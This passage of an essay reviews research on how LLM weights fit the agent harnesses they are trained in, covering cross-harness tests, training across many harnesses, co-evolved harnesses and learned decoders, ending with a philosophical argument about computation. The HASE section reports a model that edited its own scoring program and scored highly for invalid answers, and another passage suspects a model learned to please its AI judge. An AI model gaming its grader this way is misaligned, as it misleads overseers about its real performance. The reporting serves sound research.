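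Kimi-CLI may be a worse harness for these problems, since Orchard-SWE also scored 17 points lower there than in OpenHands. But OpenSWE-32B lost 59 points. If the harness accounts for about 17 of those, the model accounts for the other 42 or so. Some of that may reflect narrow training in general, since OpenSWE-32B also fell by 26 points, and Orchard-SWE by 13, when the harness stayed the same (mini-swe-agent) but the problems changed from the usual ones to software in several programming languages.

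Peng and colleagues attribute both models' failures to training in a single harness, but the two models failed in different ways. Scale-SWE produced tool calls that the other harnesses could not read, so its missing scores are almost no evidence of how well it can repair software. A program that translated its calls might recover much of that ability without changing the weights. OpenSWE-32B still wrote valid calls in Kimi-CLI but solved almost nothing, so translating the format would not have been enough. It may have misread the results, or relied on prompts and stopping points that Kimi-CLI did not provide, but the scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

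The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* distinguishes three kinds of overfitting that can cause such failures. A model can overfit to the format of tool calls, so that its calls fail to parse when the protocol changes. It can overfit to the structure of the context and behave worse when the harness arranges the history differently. It can also overfit to the harness's control flow, for instance by relying on the harness to prompt it to reflect or stop. Scale-SWE's malformed calls are a clear example of the first kind. The other two would leave every call well formed, as in OpenSWE-32B's runs, but would interfere with planning and the use of information.

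Even large models make format errors in an unfamiliar harness. While collecting examples, Peng and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, one of their teacher models, occasionally called tools that OpenHands does not have, and they discarded those attempts. Qwen3.5-397B otherwise worked well in the harness, whereas Scale-SWE produced no usable score.

### Reinforcement learning in a single harness

Switching harnesses has a milder effect when training includes reinforcement learning. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OPENFORGE RL*, built a system that lets a model train inside existing harnesses without rewriting them. A small program between the harness and the model passes each request along and records the exchange for training. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on everyday office work, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets, first by imitation and then with GRPO.

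One version trained only in ZeroClaw, a light harness for personal assistants. Another trained on the same tasks in ZeroClaw, in its larger relative OpenClaw and in Codex. Scores are the percentage of ClawEval tasks solved in a single attempt:

| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three harnesses | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

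Training in ZeroClaw also improved the model's scores in both harnesses it had never seen. Those scores rose by 3.3 and 4.6 points, compared with 13.5 in ZeroClaw, which suggests that about a quarter to a third of the benefit carried over. The gap is smaller in proportion to the starting scores. The model solved 42% more tasks than before in ZeroClaw, 29% more in OpenClaw and 38% more in Codex. The gain therefore looks more tied to ZeroClaw when measured in points than in proportion, but the low starting scores make both comparisons hard to interpret.

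Adding the other two harnesses to the training raised the score in every harness, most of all in Codex, where it went from 16.8 to 32.5. The ZeroClaw score rose by 2.5 points. It should have fallen if fitting the weights to Codex had required giving up some of their fit to ZeroClaw.

OpenClaw and Codex were also harder for the model before any training. ZeroClaw lets developers register a task's tools directly. The other two make that difficult, so Yu and colleagues described the tools in separate instruction files, which the model had to read and follow. The harnesses therefore differed in how well they suited the tasks, and familiarity would not remove all of that difference. After training in all three, the model's score in OpenClaw was still less than half its score in ZeroClaw.

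The researchers also looked at how reinforcement learning had changed the version trained in several harnesses. In ZeroClaw, general command-line calls fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of all tool calls, as the model switched to tools made for each service. This habit helps little in a harness without such tools. In Codex, the model more often checked its work by reading back what it had written, and it recovered more often after a failed command, although recovery remained its weakest skill. Checking its work should help in almost any harness. The same training can therefore teach a model some habits that suit a particular harness and some that carry over to other harnesses.

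*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) isolates the harness more carefully. It divides the harness into five components and makes three versions of each: the standing instructions, the tool interface, the presentation of results, the handling of old context, and the workflow. For example, the tools have their ordinary names, related names, or meaningless codes mixed with decoy tools that do nothing. The context handling keeps the whole history, summarises all but the last five turns, or keeps only three turns and moves the summary to a file. This gives 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible harnesses, and a model can do the same work in all of them.

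They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, either in the plainest of these harnesses or across 18 of them, on the same kind of office and workspace tasks. They then tested it in the plain harness, in 18 combinations absent from the training set, and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

| Training | Plain harness | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.80 | 37.56 |
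| Plain harness only | 59.82 | 48.12 | 46.02 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.63 | 58.60 | 49.62 |

Reinforcement learning in the plain harness raised the score by 13 points in the unseen combinations and by 8 in Claude Code, so the model had clearly learned something general. But it scored about 12 points lower in the unseen combinations than in the plain harness. Those combinations are not inherently harder, since the model trained across 18 harnesses (bottom row) lost only one point there. Nearly 11 of the 12 points therefore reflect how well the plain harness suited weights trained only in it.

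The same subtraction gives a different result for Claude Code, where the model trained in the plain harness lost 13.8 points and the one trained in 18 harnesses lost 10.0. Broader training removed only about four points of the loss. The remaining 10 points could come from Claude Code being less suited to these tasks, or from conventions that none of the 18 harnesses shared with it.

The transfer to Claude Code is also less dependable than this table suggests. Bai and colleagues used two model sizes and three sets of tasks. Training in the plain harness raised the Claude Code score by 3 to 8 points in four of the six combinations and lowered it by about one point in the other two.

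### Imitation and reinforcement compared

These losses are much smaller than those in the test by Peng and colleagues, where the copies lost 39 and 26 points outside the harness they were trained in. Imitation may tie a model to its harness more than reinforcement learning does. One possible reason is that imitation pushes the weights towards every token in a recording, including incidental phrasing specific to one harness, while reinforcement learning adjusts habits the model already has.

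One comparison by Bai and colleagues counts against that conclusion. They trained models in OpenClaw alone, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning, with about 38,400 training attempts in each case (the imitation runs went through 12,800 recordings three times). They then tested the models in Claude Code, which was new to all of them. These are averages over the three sets of tasks:

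| Training in OpenClaw | 4-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 32.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| Imitation | 35.1 | 38.1 |

Imitation carried over to the new harness slightly better than reinforcement learning did. Bai and colleagues give no scores for these models in OpenClaw, the training harness, so we can't tell which method left the larger gap between performance there and in the new harness. Still, training by imitation in a single harness doesn't always make a model fail in others, so it can't fully explain the collapse in the two-by-two test.

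How much the harnesses differ may matter more. OpenHands and mini-swe-agent differ in almost everything, including their tools and how they present results, while the 243 harnesses share the same underlying tools. OpenClaw and Claude Code are both elaborate programs and may have more in common with each other than either has with mini-swe-agent. The tasks also differ. A software repair fails unless it passes every test, so an agent that mishandles one step can lose all the credit, whereas some of the office tasks give partial credit.

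A complete two-by-two test with reinforcement learning in both rows is still missing. Bai and colleagues are close to having one. To check that their results did not depend on the plain harness, they trained the smaller model separately in three more of the 243 harnesses, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Running each of the four trained copies, including the one from the plain harness, in the other three harnesses would give a four-by-four version of the test, with the same method, tasks and starting weights throughout.

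### Training across many harnesses

If weights fit a harness because they were trained in no other, the obvious remedy is to vary the harness during training. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes doing this at large scale, with reinforcement learning in mini-swe-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, OpenHands and others. The team chose mini-swe-agent because its simple loop gives a clean record of each attempt, and the larger programs because they shorten and rearrange the context much as deployed products do. The resulting model is strong, but most of its scores were measured in Claude Code, one of the harnesses it trained in. The report doesn't compare it with a version trained in a single harness, so we can't tell from it how much the variety contributed.

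Bai and colleagues made that comparison, and they also asked which harnesses to include. In their set of 18, each version of each component appears in six harnesses, and each pair of versions from two different components appears in exactly two. The meaningless tool names therefore appear with every kind of context handling and every kind of workflow, so the model can't learn to associate them with any particular one. Eighteen is the smallest number of harnesses that allows this balance with five components in three versions each. Each task also appears in two very similar harnesses, so the model sees the same problem under slightly different conditions.

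Most of the benefit came from the first few harnesses. On one set of tasks, the smaller model scored 37.3 in unseen combinations after training in one harness, 48.8 after training in three and 52.8 after training in the balanced 18. Training in a random 18 gave 47.9, no better than training in three well-chosen ones. Training in all 243 gave a lower score than the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used in the test. The total amount of training was the same each time, so the model trained only a little in each of the 243 harnesses.

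The model had been trained on every component version in the "unseen" combinations, but not in those arrangements. Claude Code is a stricter test, and the gain there was smaller. The model scored 39.0 after training in one harness, 43.8 after three and 45.4 after 18.

The choice of a single training harness matters almost as much as the number of harnesses. The plain harness in the main comparison gave the weakest results of the four that Bai and colleagues each used alone for training. Averaged over the three sets of tasks, the smaller model scored 28.6 in Claude Code after training in the plain harness and 37.2 after training in all 18. But it scored 36.1 after training in just one of the others, which had decoy tools, cluttered results, aggressive summarising and compulsory planning. Training in all 18 instead of that one added only about one point in Claude Code, although it added five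 in the unseen combinations. A model may learn much of what it needs for other awkward harnesses by training in one, perhaps because it can't rely on familiar tool names or a complete history.

Models trained in a variety of harnesses seem to learn more than new formats. An AI judge rated 200 attempts in each of the unseen combinations for six skills. Training in 18 harnesses rather than one most improved the models' ability to keep track of progress, follow the required workflow and recover from errors. Their ability to read results in unfamiliar layouts improved less.

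Training a model in several harnesses lowers its score in a single harness in some experiments and barely changes it in others. In Bai and colleagues' main comparison, training across 18 harnesses lowered the larger model's score in the plain harness by only 0.19 points. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-S*, found larger drops on some tasks when they simply mixed harnesses. They trained Qwen3.5 models with GRPO in DeepSeek's harness, either alone or mixed in fixed proportions with Claude Code or with modified copies of the same harness. Mixed training lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate in the original DeepSeek harness by 1 to 2 points on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, and on a set of database tasks, but raised it by 1 to 2 points on software repair.

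Their own method brings in other harnesses only when the original one fails. Beforehand, an AI editor makes many modified copies, each meant to repair a particular kind of failure. During training, the model attempts every task eight times in the original harness. If all eight attempts fail, there would be nothing for GRPO to learn from, so a group of language models chooses eight of the modified harnesses and the model tries once in each. The learner then trains on those attempts instead. Average success rates for the smaller model, all measured in the original harness, were:

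| Training | AppWorld | Software repair | Databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 17.5% | 56.9% |
| Original harness only | 49.0% | 22.5% | 64.0% |
| Original harness, with extra attempts after failure | 51.9% | 23.3% | 64.7% |
| Modified harnesses after failure | 56.9% | 28.8% | 71.0% |

Extra attempts in the original harness account for some of the improvement, but the modified harnesses add another 5 to 6 points on each set of tasks. The model learned from attempts in one harness and used what it learned in another. In one case, all eight attempts to regain access to a payment account had failed, but in a modified harness the model read the reset code from an email, changed the password and checked that the new one worked. After training, the model followed the same steps in the original harness for a shopping account it had not trained on. A model trained only in the original harness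 requested the code and read the inbox but did not change the password.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the modified harnesses still helped the model after training. Before training, letting the language models pick the best harness for each task raised the success rate on AppWorld by 13.5 points over the original harness. After training, the gain was only 4.6 points. The model had become less dependent on the modified harnesses because its weights alone now provided much of the same help. It still depended somewhat on the harness. The trained model did better than its rivals in Claude Code and OpenClaw, neither of which it had used in training, but it scored lower in both than in the original harness.

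Developers can therefore produce a close fit between weights and harness by training in one harness, or loosen it by training in several, sometimes with no noticeable loss of performance in the original harness. A model trained across 18 harnesses needs a harness as much as before, but it no longer does much better in one particular harness than in closely related ones. The first half of the integration argument's factual claim is true of such a model only in a weak sense, although the model may perform just as well in the plain harness as one trained only there.

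### Comparing leading models

Outsiders can't run the full test on the leading commercial models because they can't train a second copy. They can compare a model's performance in its native harness, the one its developer builds, with its performance in a generic one. That fills only one row of the table, and a lower score in the generic harness could again mean either that the native harness is better or that the weights are adapted to it.

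Using two companies' models gets around this. One could run a Claude model and a GPT model in both Claude Code and Codex. The models differ in many ways, but a general difference in strength would appear in both harnesses, and a general difference between the harnesses would appear with both models, so the formula for *F* removes both. A positive result would still not show that training had fitted the models to their harnesses, since a company also revises its harness to suit its models.

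Scores in a single shared harness at least show that leading models don't collapse outside their native one. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol ran in DeepSeek's harness and performed about as well there as DeepSeek's own v4-Flash model:

| Model in DeepSeek's harness | AppWorld | Software repair | Databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 76.3% | 47.5% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 77.6% | 46.3% | 70.4% |

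GPT-6-Sol might have done even better in Codex, but nothing here resembles OpenSWE-32B's fall to 3.6%. The ten leading models that Peng and colleagues list for comparison also did well with SWE-agent, a harness that came out of academic research, scoring between 75.0% and 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent has been public since 2024, so their developers may well have included it in training. These scores therefore don't prove that the models can handle every harness.

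Testing every model in the same harness also does not remove differences in how much practice each model has had with that harness. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* uses Claude Code, with the same tools and settings, for most of its comparisons between models, so that differences in score should reflect ability. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software repair, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 69.2, KAT-Coder-V2.5 scored 65.2 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 62.1. But Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness, and KAT-Coder-V2.5 trained in it.

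Ranking models in a single fixed harness could mislead badly, as the two copies in the software-repair test show. The copy trained in mini-swe-agent scored 57.9% there, against 28.0% for the other copy, but only 19.0% in OpenHands, where the other copy scored 53.5%. The two harnesses would therefore give opposite rankings, and neither ranking would show which copy was better at repairing software.

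## Whether the control code adapts to the weights

Swapping harnesses between two models can show that weights and harness fit each other, but not which one was changed to produce the fit. A locksmith can make a key fit an old lock by filing only the key. Ordinary reinforcement learning likewise updates the weights and leaves the decoder and harness unchanged. Even the strong fit in the software-repair test arose without any change to either harness.

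The integration argument also depends on developers having adjusted the control code to suit the weights. Evidence of that has to come from code that changes, either because engineers revise it by hand between training runs or because an automatic procedure revises it, sometimes in the same loop that trains the weights. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* points out that a harness can even change in the middle of a run, when an agent edits its own tools.

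Control code has adapted to a model's weights only if that model's behaviour guided the code's revision and the revised code suits that model better than it suits others. Adding a better search engine is not necessarily such an adaptation, because it helps any model that can write a query.

### Revisions by hand

People routinely adjust control code after observing what a model does. For example, vLLM has separate parsers for different model families, developers recommend temperatures that keep their models out of loops, and OpenAI changed how Codex compacts long sessions. But the code isn't closely fitted to each model's weights, since one parser serves a whole family and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 share a recommended temperature.

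Some companies revise the harness and train the weights as one project. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, describes in *training a legal agent with applied compute* how it trained the open model GLM-5.1 to do long legal assignments. The trained model met all the graders' criteria on 12.6% of the tasks. Harvey credits this result to work on the harness, the grading and the compaction as well as to reinforcement learning, and argues that developers can't treat these as separate problems.

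Hand-made adjustments also go out of date. Karten, Zhang and Thomas complain in *Prime Agent* that most harnesses were designed for earlier models, so newer models have to work around fixed tool formats and compaction they no longer need. They were announcing a replacement, so they had a reason to stress the problem. If they are right, though, many harnesses in use are adapted to weights that few people still run.

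### A model that edits its own harness

An automatic procedure can revise the harness much more often. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, trained Qwen3-8B with a method called HASE, in which the same model does the tasks and proposes changes to its harness. In one experiment it had to choose among 22 diseases from a patient's description. It could rewrite the code that retrieves similar past cases and the code that arranges notes in its memory. Training runs in phases:

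1. The model makes many attempts at each task. In any attempt it may answer at once, or it may first read and rewrite the harness's files and then answer using the edited version.
2. The reward depends on the answer. An edit earns nothing by itself, but the whole attempt, edit included, gets the reward for the answer it led to.
3. GRPO updates the weights. The edits vanish when the attempt ends, except that the system saves a copy of each edit that did better than the current harness on the same task.
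4. After one or more rounds of this, a fixed program screens the saved edits, tests the most promising on separate validation cases and installs the best one. Every attempt in the next phase starts from that harness.

The weights can therefore change several times for each change to the harness. To decide which edits to save in step 3, HASE computes

$$\max\{0,\ R(h') - R(h)\}$$

where *R*(*h'*) is the reward with the edited harness and *R*(*h*) is the reward with the current one. A lucky guess can produce a positive score, which is why the final choice rests on the validation cases.

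One patient described a high fever, weakness and muscle pain. The original harness retrieved recent cases regardless of their symptoms, and the model guessed pneumonia. The model then rewrote the retrieval code to count shared symptoms, received cases of dengue and typhoid, and correctly answered dengue. It earned 0.5 instead of 1 because this was its second try. After training, the harness gave 87.0% accuracy on new patients, compared with 59.4% for Qwen3-8B with five worked examples in its prompt.

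It is less clear that this harness had adapted to the weights. The model in training wrote all the edits, and its rewards determined which ones HASE saved. But the final tests on validation cases used the base Qwen3-8B, so the installed edit was the one that worked best with the weights from before training. Retrieving patients with similar symptoms would presumably help most models anyway.

Luo and colleagues ran their ablation, an experiment that switches off one part of the method, on the geometry problem of placing 11 points in an equilateral triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Here the model could edit the program that scores its answers, and the researchers had deliberately left out a check that the points lie inside the triangle. The model soon placed points far outside it and scored 0.027 for a worthless answer. HASE compares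 such scores with those of a second scoring program that the model can't edit. When the two disagreed, HASE accepted an edit that added the missing check.

With the weights frozen, HASE still repaired the scoring program, but the best valid arrangement stalled at 0.0219. Training the weights as well raised this to 0.0361. The ablation compares only these two runs, so it does not show how well training the weights would do with an unchanged harness. The repair does not depend on the model's weights, because points outside the triangle are invalid whichever model places them.

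### When two improvements add up

Other joint methods also beat changing the harness alone. In *HarnessX* (2026), adding reinforcement learning to automatic harness revision improved results by a further 4.7%. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a larger difference for SIA, a system that decides as it runs whether to update the harness or the weights. SIA scored 70.1% on a test of legal knowledge, compared with 50.0% when it could revise only the harness.

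Gains like these needn't involve any fit. Suppose a model scores 40% at the start, 50% with a new harness and 55% with new weights. If the two improvements are independent, the new harness and new weights together should score about 65%. The measure of fit from the two-by-two test applies here too, with the old weights and old harness as one matched pair and the new ones as the other:

$$F = \frac{40 + 65}{2} - \frac{50 + 55}{2} = 0$$

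A combined score of 75% would give an *F* of 5, because each change would add ten more points if the other were also made. Showing this requires all four scores, including those of the new weights in the old harness and the old weights in the new harness.

In *HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 diagnoses failed attempts and rewrites the harness's planning, tools and memory in each of three rounds. The system keeps two of the resulting harnesses. For each one, it trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model, to imitate the successful attempts made in that harness. The stated purpose is to make the model compatible with its harness, not stronger in general.

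With Qwen3-4B on tasks that use a film database, the method reached 76%, compared with 64% for GRPO alone and 45% for the best method that changed only the harness. Its lead over the strongest alternative was usually smaller, averaging 3.6 points, and on one set of questions GRPO alone did slightly better. These comparisons support training the weights and harness together. But each alternative produced its own harness or its own weights, so the comparisons don't provide the four scores needed to distinguish compatibility between the weights and harness from independent improvements in each.

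Harness-R1 adapts the harness to the weights more explicitly. *Harness-R1 Checkpoints*, by ShaoShuai0605, describes how one model was first trained with reinforcement learning to edit the harness of another, a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B. After the second model was fine-tuned, the editor was trained further with the new version. This extra training makes sense only if different weights need different edits.

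### Evolved harnesses with other models

If an automatically revised harness suits only the model it evolved with, it should do little for other models. In *HARNESS COMPASS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) evolved a harness for GPT-5.4 while keeping the model's weights fixed. They started with a short prompt and a single shell command. In each iteration, an editing model read GPT-5.4's attempts at software repair and GPT-5.4's reports of problems with the harness. It ignored any reported problem that the record of the attempt didn't support. After five iterations, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 54% to 66%.

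The evolved harness also improved the scores of other models, whose behaviour had played no part in the edits, so at least some of the gain was general. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had barred edits that mentioned particular tasks, but not edits that suited only GPT-5.4. They describe the best harness as specific to a model and in need of retuning whenever the model changes. That is compatible with a general gain, since a harness can help many models while helping one of them most. To find the part of the gain that is specific to a model, one would have to evolve a second harness with another model, then run each model with the other's harness.

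*Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) found a more fragile fit between harness and model. The researchers evolved harnesses for weaker models, from the Qwen3-Coder and Gemma 4 families, on seven kinds of business task. A stronger model often did even better with these harnesses, so they didn't work only for the models they had evolved with. The researchers then trained the weaker models to imitate the stronger model's complete attempts in the evolved harness. Scores fell on all seven tasks, by 4 to 30 points, although the same kind of training had helped in the original harness.

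Their explanation is that the weaker models copied the stronger model's way of planning without the skill to carry it out, and so stopped working in the way the harness had evolved to support. To fix this, they let the weaker model make its own attempt, found the step where it went wrong, and had the stronger model rewrite only that step. Training on these corrections preserved the weaker model's style of planning and improved its scores. If they are right, the harness had adapted to a way of working that the weaker model needed but a stronger one could do without.

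A student project at Stanford gives an even clearer case. The students built a harness for legal work that classifies each assignment, ties claims to source documents and makes the model draft in stages with repairs. It came from about 200 rounds of automatic search with Qwen3.5-9B's weights frozen, with fixes by Codex. They compared it with a plain default harness on 188 tasks. The scores are the share of the graders' criteria that the drafts met:

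| Model | Default harness | Legal harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.29% | 69.14% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after imitation | 39.91% | 62.67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after reinforcement learning | 67.49% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.48% | 75.63% |

The legal harness raised the untrained small model's score by 29 points and lowered GPT-5.5's by 10. The value of *F* for these two models is about 19 points. A generally better harness would have helped both, so this one had adapted to something about the small model, which may simply be its weakness. A model that plans poorly benefits from compulsory stages, which could get in the way of one that plans well. If so, another 9-billion-parameter model might have gained just as much.

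*HarnessX* reports a similar pattern. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, automatically revising the harness raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 44.0 points and that of the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 11.2. Automatic revision can thus fit control code to a model, but the results so far mostly show it fitting the model's level of ability and planning habits, which many sets of weights could share.

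### Decoders with learned settings

The harnesses in these experiments changed through edits to text and code. A decoder can also be trained with gradients, as the network is. AutoDeco, a system from 2025, adds two small networks to a language model whose own weights stay frozen. At each step, both networks take as input the vector *h* from which the model computes its logits. One outputs a temperature and the other a top-p value, and the sampler uses these settings for that token, so the operator no longer has to choose them.

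The added networks learn from recorded text, like a model in supervised fine-tuning. The training raises the probability of each recorded token, after temperature and truncation, by changing the settings instead of the logits. Ordinary top-p makes an abrupt cut and so gives training no slope to follow, but AutoDeco gets round this during training with a gradual version that shrinks the probabilities of unlikely tokens. For the temperature, the slope is simple. If the recorded token is *y*, then before truncation

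$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial T} = \frac{\bar z - z_y}{T^2}, \qquad \bar z = \sum_j p_j z_j$$

In the running example, the logits of "So", "Wait" and "But" are 2, 1 and 0, and their probability-weighted average at temperature 1 is 1.575. If the recorded text continues with "So", the slope is −0.425 and training lowers the temperature. If it continues with "Wait", the slope is +0.575 and training raises it. Over many examples, the added network learns to predict low temperatures where the model's most probable token is usually the recorded one, and higher temperatures where it often isn't.

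The decoder adapts to the weights of one particular model, because its added networks are trained to read that model's internal vectors. They could not use another model's vectors without new training. The language model does not adapt to the decoder, since its weights never change. Training both at once with reinforcement learning would allow each to adjust to the other.

When the temperature is learned, only part of the sampler has moved into the weights. Dividing the logits by the temperature is one more calculation between the context and the probabilities. An engineer could relabel that division as the network's last layer and always run the resulting network at temperature 1, and every probability would stay the same. Choosing the temperature is therefore part of the learned computation, but ordinary code still picks the token.

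Parts of a harness that programmers used to write as fixed code can similarly become the model's output. During reinforcement learning, Ornith (2026), a developer of open models, has its Ornith-1.5 models write a scaffold (a task-specific piece of harness) for each task and then attempt the task with it. Some other program still has to run the scaffold.

### Training that makes a harness unnecessary

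Training can also make a model less dependent on its harness, by teaching it to do on its own what the harness used to make it do, until developers can remove the harness. The model's dependence had already fallen in the experiments on simulated apps, where modified harnesses helped it much less after training than before.

*Harness-Zero* (Song, 2026) describes a method designed for absorption. It uses a specialised harness that helps the model and a plain one in which the model will eventually run. The two harnesses offer different actions and information, so recordings from one can't be used directly to train the model for the other. The model works in the plain harness while a second agent, guided by the specialised harness, corrects its responses before they take effect. The model then learns to imitate the corrected attempts.

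Before training, the model solved 23.3% of the tasks in the plain harness and 41.7% in the specialised one. After training, it solved 44.3% in the plain harness. It may have exceeded 41.7% because the correcting agent taught it more than the specialised harness contained. The trained model's behaviour is also evidence that it absorbed the specialised harness. Across 28 patterns of behaviour that this harness had produced and the untrained model lacked, the trained model recovered 82.3% on average.

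Training Qwen3.5-9B to imitate recorded runs in the legal harness did not teach it to work without that harness. The trained model scored 62.67% with the harness, about 6.5 points below the untrained model, and 39.91% without it, almost the same as the untrained model. It had learned to produce the sort of text found in those runs but still relied on the harness to organise the work. Another method, which corrected the model's next-token probabilities during its own attempts in the default harness, did somewhat better at 45.85%. Like the corrections in *Harness-Zero*, it trained the model in the setting where it would later have to work without the legal harness.

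After reinforcement learning, the same model scored 67.49% in the default harness, close to the 69.14% it had scored in the legal harness before training. It no longer needed the legal harness to do about that well, but this alone doesn't show that it had absorbed the harness's procedure. The reward came from the graders' criteria, so the model may have found another way to satisfy them. It may also have learned to write what GPT-5.4-mini scores highly, since that AI judge supplied both the rewards and the test scores. No version of the small model met every criterion on any of the 188 tasks.

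Running the reinforcement-trained model in the legal harness would have helped distinguish these possibilities. The harness should add little if the model had learned the procedure, but it might still help if the model had learned something different.

### Small weights for one harness

In November 2026, Hugging Face took the opposite approach. Its *Introducing harness adapters* (2026) presents LoRA adapters that fit a model to a harness the user has already chosen. According to らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026), the developers froze Qwen3.8-27B and used reinforcement learning to train a separate adapter in each of three harnesses (pi, Hermes Agent and OpenCode). In pi, the adapter raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 39% to 55% and cut the average attempt from about 2,900 tokens to 1,500.

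The saving in tokens suggests that the model had been putting much of its effort into learning how to use the harness. Burtenshaw and Younes B (2026), who report on adapters for six harnesses in *Harness Adapters for All, Now!*, say that a model with little practice in a harness can waste time working out its tools by trial and error. An adapter doesn't change the harness, so here again the model is fitted to the harness. Unlike ordinary training, an adapter keeps the new weights separate, so a user can remove them and have the original model back.

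It is also uncertain whether each adapter is specific to its harness. Practice on command-line tasks should improve a model's command-line work in any harness, which may explain some of the 16-point gain in pi. 林 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face推微調技術 開源模型解題率飆破六成* that the team also merged the three adapters into a single "super adapter" that works across all three harnesses. If the merged adapter keeps most of the gains, the model can be fitted to one of these harnesses without losing its fit to the others, which would match the result of the experiments with training across many harnesses.

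## From present dependence to being part of the system

Most control code suits a whole family of models, or a level of ability, better than it suits any one set of weights. This is a weakness in an argument that relies on mutual adjustment. A simpler version of the integration argument leaves adjustment out and relies only on what the weights and the control code need from each other while they run:

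1. The weights produce reasoning only when suitable control code runs with them.
2. The control code produces no reasoning without the weights.
3. If two components produce something only together, both are parts of the system that produces it.
4. The control code is therefore part of the system that implements the model's reasoning.

This version of the argument would apply equally to a model that learned by imitation and now runs with a sampler it never trained with. If the argument worked, nobody would need to show that the weights and the control code had adapted to each other.

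### Do they need each other?

A network can do something like reasoning before the decoder samples a token. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how a network continues the words "Michael Jordan plays". The network carries information from the first name to the second, combines the two into a representation of the player, retrieves his sport and gives "basketball" a high logit.

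To write out a solution to a mathematics problem, a model needs something to pick the tokens and add them to the text. A person with dice and a table of probabilities could do that job, though very slowly, and in the experiments with changed settings, many different samplers did it about equally well. The weights therefore need a sampler, but not a particular one. They can often do without most of the harness, because a model can solve many problems from a prompt without tools.

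The sampler shows most clearly that the control code depends on the weights, since it would turn random logits into random tokens. A harness with a code interpreter is a harder case. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, short programs replaced long calculations that the model had written out in text. If those calculations were reasoning, the interpreter now does some of the reasoning, although the model still has to write the program.

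The third premise is the weakest. A data centre's power supply also satisfies the first two, since neither the weights nor the electricity produces reasoning without the other, and so does its cooling system. One can count all of these as parts of one large system, but then being part of the system no longer distinguishes a sampler from a cooling fan. Including the sampler but not the fan requires a theory of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation.

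### Implementing a computation

The best-known theory comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper he wrote in 1993, proposes that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The simplest case is a finite automaton, which is a list of rules of the form

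$$(S, I) \rightarrow (S', O')$$

Under each rule, an automaton in state *S* that receives input *I* moves to state *S'* and produces output *O'*. A turnstile implements an automaton with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. To implement an automaton, a system must have physical states that correspond to the automaton's formal states, and each physical state and input must reliably cause the next state and output that the rules specify.

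The rules must also hold for cases that never come up. A turnstile that nobody touches all day, for example, would still have opened for a coin. Without this requirement almost anything would implement almost any computation, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued. A rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states, and we can label them afterwards with the states of any automaton that takes no input. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers replies that causal relations between the physical states have to mirror the formal relations between the automaton's states. The labels fit the states the rock actually went through, but they don't make it true that the rock would have followed the automaton's other rules if it had been in other states.

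For more complicated computations, Chalmers describes the state as a list of components, [*S*<sup>1</sup>, *S*<sup>2</sup>, ...]. Each component corresponds to a separate element of the physical system, and the rules specify how each depends on the others. This excludes the fan, because it has to run for the rules to hold but no component of the computation corresponds to it.

A component can be passive, however. When Chalmers applies the theory to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, he includes every square of the tape in the machine's state, even though the tape does nothing by itself. By the same standard, the text a language model has written so far can be part of the state of a computation.

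Chalmers adds that one system can implement many computations at once, and that there is no single computation that a physical object performs. His desktop computer, for example, was running a text editor and a clock program at the same time. So we have to specify a computation before we can say whether a sampler is part of the system that implements it.

### Two computations in one machine

One candidate is the next-token function, which takes a context and gives the logits for the next token. Its rules involve the context, the weights and the vectors that the layers compute. The network implements this function by itself, and the sampler is outside that system, as is the screen on which a user reads the answer.

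The other candidate is the generating process, which produces a whole chain of reasoning. At each step *t* it follows the rules

$$z_t = f_\theta(c_t), \qquad y_t = D(z_t, r_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus y_t$$

until *y<sub>t</sub>* is a stop token. Here *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the network, *c<sub>t</sub>* the context, *r<sub>t</sub>* a pseudo-random number, *D* the decoder's rule for picking a token, and ⊕ means adding the token to the end of the text. The middle rule requires something in the machine that picks tokens in the right way for any logits that might arrive, and the sampler does this. In the running example, the number 0.70 picked "Wait". If the logit of "So" had been 3 instead of 2, its stretch of the line would have reached 0.84, and the same number would have picked "So".

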